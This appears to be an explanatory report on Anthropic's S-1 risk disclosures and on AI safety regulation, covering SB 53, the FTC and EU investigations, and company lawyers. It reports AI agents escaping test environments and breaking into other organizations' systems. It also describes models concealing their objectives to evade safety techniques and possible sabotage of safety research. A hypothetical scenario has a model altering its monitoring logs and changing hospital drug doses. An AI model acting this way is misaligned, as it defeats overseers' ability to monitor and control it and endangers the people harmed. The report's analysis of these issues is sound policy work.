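The risk factors section of Anthropic's S-1, which lists what could go wrong, fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the section's length with that of other technology companies' filings, and reports 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta.

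Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that some people inside the company share this concern. It sees a more immediate risk in its reliance on Claude, which writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how aligned they are. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

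Lawyers have good reason to put such warnings in writing, because courts are less likely to find an optimistic forecast misleading if the company described specific risks alongside it. In 1995 Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so the warnings matter more in an S-1 than in later reports.

But a company can also mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023, the federal appeals court for California let investors sue Facebook on this theory over a warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data. After the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, its lawyers could not safely treat unauthorized access by Claude as hypothetical. Some of the wording suggests they knew this. Anthropic wrote that criminals "have already conducted" major cyberattacks with AI, and that its public positions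 "have attracted, and may continue to attract" political criticism.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the S-1, despite the length of the warnings. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

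His criticism and Mills's count of 69,800 words can both be right, since very few of those words may be about extinction. He also has a point about emphasis, because Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and a reader who knew that might expect more than a brief mention. But few companies have told investors that their product might threaten humanity, and the passages on concealment and internal sabotage are unusually specific. The tone alone is unlikely to create liability under Section 11, since a plaintiff would need to show that Anthropic left out a fact it knew.

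Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Anthropic is therefore asking investors to fund a practice that, according to its own risk factors, could cause it to lose control of its models. Securities law allows this as long as Anthropic discloses both the plan and the risk.

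### Political and legal risk

Anthropic also warns that its public positions on regulation and safety could cost it money by leading to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These could include investigations, selective use of rules, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa decisions that hurt its staff. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relays Axios' observation that Anthropic does not name President Trump or his administration.

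Companies that work for governments often warn investors about changes in policy, but they much more rarely name their own speech as the cause. Anthropic does, and adds that it expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out. That makes it harder for stockholders to complain later that the advocacy surprised them. The warning also matches the retaliation claim that Anthropic won in California. The lawyers had to keep the two accounts consistent because the Justice Department can also read the prospectus.

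Anthropic tells investors that the dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, which would give Hester's commercial team more to negotiate. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic also warns that its governance may make it hard for the new stockholders to replace directors and managers.

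The other government matters in the S-1 include a possible return of export controls, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, and a White House framework for reviewing models before release. Anthropic also warns that antitrust regulators could examine its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Less than four weeks after Anthropic published that warning, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom bought more of its stock in the private sale.

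## Safety laws and government investigations, August to December 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's promises about the safety of its models were mostly voluntary, and breaking one would have done the company little harm beyond damaging its reputation. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Anthropic endorsed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. By fall 2026, the company also faced inquiries from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission, after AI agents got out of test environments and into other organizations' computers.

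### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", and Anthropic easily qualifies as one. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

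Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits these risks, including the risks of using models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

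The company also has to follow its framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes in its guide to AI regulation that this requirement makes the framework's commitments legally binding. Lawyers therefore have a reason to check the wording closely. The state can enforce a commitment such as "We will test each model before internal use", but if the company writes "we aim to" instead, it has more room to argue that it complied.

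Anthropic keeps its binding commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and uses a looser definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 still applies to statements in the voluntary policy, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

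Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A finding that it had misled the public about safety would probably cost it far more in lost customers and stockholder lawsuits than in fines.

### One incident and its deadlines

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside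 a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose that on Monday, January 11, 2027, an Anthropic engineer finds that a model used for internal research has altered the logs that staff use to monitor it. Nobody was hurt and nobody was testing the model for deception, so only the fourth kind could apply. Whether the risk is materially higher depends partly on the technical question of what the model could have done while the logs were wrong, and partly on the legal meaning of "materially", which the statute does not define.

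| Date | Event | What SB 53 requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 11 | Engineer finds the altered logs | A report by January 26, if this is a critical safety incident |
| January 14, 3 p.m. | Staff find that the model also changed drug doses in a hospital's system | Disclosure to a suitable authority, such as the police, by 3 p.m. on January 15 |
| January 26 | Fifteen days are up | A report giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
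| February 5 | Staff find an earlier case from December | An amended report is allowed but not required |
| February 10 | Anthropic makes an important change to its framework | Publication of the change, with reasons, by March 12 |

The 24-hour deadline applies only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law does not require Anthropic to call a hospital.

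"Discovering" is also undefined. The company could argue that it discovered an incident only when analysts confirmed, say on January 20, that the model had changed the logs deliberately, which would move the deadline to February 4. A careful lawyer would count from January 11, file a report based on what was known, and amend it later. Since Anthropic is now a listed company, the lawyer would also have to consider whether this was a material cybersecurity incident under SEC rules. If so, the company would have four business days after reaching that conclusion to tell investors.

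### The incidents the law missed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the first well-known escape, but the state said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 were probably below the threshold too, because the company reported no deaths or injuries, and a break-in that does limited damage is far from a $1 billion loss.

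State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and tougher bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

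*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors, defends the basic design of SB 53, which lets companies choose their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows the state to check it. The report still calls on California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the report before becoming Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will read any incident report Anthropic files.

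### Employees who raise concerns

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to prevent these reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

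Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the company's investigation. Every quarter, the company shares each report and the response to it with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in that report.

The definition of a covered employee leaves out most of the staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed it. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger is not covered. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reports a suspected violation, so the gap is largest where conduct is dangerous but legal.

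A company lawyer who advises the safety team might count as a covered employee under SB 53, which has no exception for lawyers or privileged information. The general whistleblower law does have an exception, which lets employers act against employees who breach attorney-client privilege. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality would probably still limit what he or she could tell the attorney general, so a safety researcher at Anthropic is freer than Leichty to report a danger to the state.

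### Lawyers in Anthropic's own policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives no lawyer a named role in its governance rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, a job that other companies would give to the legal department.

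Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it to that officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. That executive could be Leichty or Israel, but the policy does not require it. Anthropic revised its separate whistleblowing policy in February and published the update in March (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement mentions more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries, but does not mention lawyers either.

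Anthropic has a reasonable case for leaving lawyers out. A worried employee may hesitate to confide in a lawyer whose client is the company, and a report addressed to the general counsel could be treated as privileged, which would make it hard for outsiders to see.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and may remove passages to comply with export controls, national security restrictions or contracts. Lawyers presumably still help decide what must be removed. The policy also bars non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from raising safety concerns, and the legal department normally drafts employment agreements.

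### The Federal Trade Commission

On September 30, Walker (2026) reported the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the commission sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses before deciding whether to sue. CBS News attributed the demands to growing public concern about frontier models in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

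Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, broke the news for Axios that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

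The FTC is relying on its old power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test fits the summer's incidents poorly because the victims were organizations whose computers the agents entered, and most were probably not customers. Deception looks easier to prove. If Anthropic told customers that it kept its models securely contained, and its records show that staff knew otherwise, the agency would not need to prove that any customer lost money. The request for marketing materials is consistent with a deception case.

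The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It can seek an order governing the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and then collect more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order. The agency has also made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

Anthropic has responded publicly by warning investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to the same Axios report.

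The demands arrived on October 14, twelve days before Anthropic published its S-1. The lawyers already had to keep the S-1 consistent with the company's case against the Pentagon. The executives' sworn statements to the FTC now have to be consistent with the S-1, the Pentagon case and the company's filings under SB 53.

### The European Commission

Anthropic could face a much larger fine in Europe. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

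The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. In 2025, Anthropic also signed the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with 15 in California. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would be $510 million. The Commission can also fine providers for giving it incomplete or misleading answers.

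Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the act because it exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. On that reading, the Commission could not enforce the act over an unreleased model that got out during a test.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do. Nobody planned these break-ins, so this exception may not apply even though the agents reached real companies' servers. The Commission has a stronger argument in the provision on systemic risk, which expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. A developer could hardly meet that duty if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would also do little to protect a developer whose model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened.

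Anthropic could also argue that the conduct came before the Commission's power to fine, which took effect three days after the company disclosed its three incidents on July 30. The underlying duties had applied since August 2025, so the Commission may respond that only the enforcement was new. European courts still look closely at penalties for conduct that nobody could fine at the time.

### Auditors by December 31, evaluators already inside

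The White House has asked for less, but on a shorter schedule. On December 3 it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

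The accord is voluntary, so it sets no penalty for missing a deadline. But the FTC would have a straightforward deception case against a company that falsely told customers it was complying. The companies must hire auditors a month before they know the minimum standard, so Anthropic's lawyers will presumably want a contract that lets them change the scope of the audit in February. Anthropic has less to set up than some of the other companies because its scaling policy already calls for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

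Meanwhile, Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access like that of employees, on terms it had set itself. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legally requiring AI companies to have evaluators inside them.

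METR is in a weaker position than a bank examiner, because its access comes from an agreement with the company it examines rather than from a statute backed by a regulator's power. Under federal law, a bank does not lose attorney-client privilege over a document by showing it to its regulator. No such statute covers METR, so if Anthropic shows METR a legal memo about an incident, an opponent in a lawsuit could argue that the company has given up the privilege. This probably explains a footnote in the scaling policy that lets Anthropic withhold information from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger its "legal right to treat it as confidential". Anthropic expects such cases to be uncommon.

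METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and published its findings on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But Anthropic also showed METR examples that were redacted from the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic let METR publish that criticism.

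### Whether lawyers discourage candor

People often complain that company lawyers teach employees not to write things down. General Motors is the best-documented example. In 2014 the company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch was later linked to 124 deaths. Some employees told Valukas that they had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. The company's lawyers had been settling lawsuits over the crashes, but the general counsel did not hear about the switch until 2014.

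For years Google taught employees to copy a lawyer on sensitive emails and ask for advice, which made ordinary business messages look privileged. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's antitrust case over Google's search engine, criticized the practice in 2024 but did not punish the company for it.

Anthropic has had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and that some had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed one. He wrote that Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Such clauses are routine in severance agreements, and a lawyer could easily have included them without meaning to silence anyone about AI risk. The scaling policy now forbids using them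 to do so.

Defenders of company lawyers reply that people speak more freely when a court cannot read the transcript. The *Upjohn* case supports them, because privilege protected the company's inquiry without hiding the wrongdoing. In the 1970s the drug company Upjohn learned that a subsidiary might have bribed foreign officials. Its general counsel sent managers a confidential questionnaire, and outside lawyers interviewed them. Upjohn then voluntarily told the SEC and the tax authorities about the payments. The Supreme Court let it withhold the questionnaires and interview notes, but the government already knew about the payments and could question the same employees itself.

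Lawyer-led investigations do not always work so well. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed dozens of people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers in charge of an investigation often tell the technical experts not to write a full report or recommend fixes, in case a court orders the company to hand it over. This worry is realistic, since a federal court made Capital One give its opponents such a report in 2020. But it means the engineers learn less about how to prevent another breach. An AI company that investigated an escaped agent this way could protect itself in court but fail to fix the flaw that let the agent escape.

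After hackers stole its customers' card data in 2013, the retailer Target set up two teams. One investigated the breach for ordinary business reasons and the other worked for the lawyers, and a court protected most of the second team's work from disclosure. Anthropic could do the same, with a full technical report for engineers and METR and a separate legal analysis of liability. But the EU's top court ruled in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege does not cover a company's own lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could obtain a memo by Leichty that is privileged in the United States.

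Disclosure law can also encourage companies to disclose, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the first amendment to its S-1, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the second, filed on November 10, it reported that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This was alarming news for investors, and the roadshow began that day, but Anthropic had a strong reason to include it because the company could be liable for leaving an important fact out of the prospectus. It might have announced the finding anyway.

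Under the scaling policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably was not past it. Zinner points out that this statement and the amendment can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress. Anthropic could therefore tell investors that it had met the threshold and still maintain that no existing model required the review.

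A defensive response to investigators can become part of the case against a company. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that he accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reported that he blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

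On this evidence, the complaint about lawyers is strongest for internal records and weakest for events that companies must disclose by law. The summer's incidents fall somewhere in between. Anthropic disclosed its three cases even though SB 53 probably did not require it to. Within three months the FTC and the European Commission were asking questions, so a cautious lawyer at another AI company could conclude that silence would have been safer.

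Aviation regulators dealt with this problem decades ago. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for it, so pilots report mistakes that nobody else noticed. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but reporting an incident doesn't protect a company from penalties or lawsuits.
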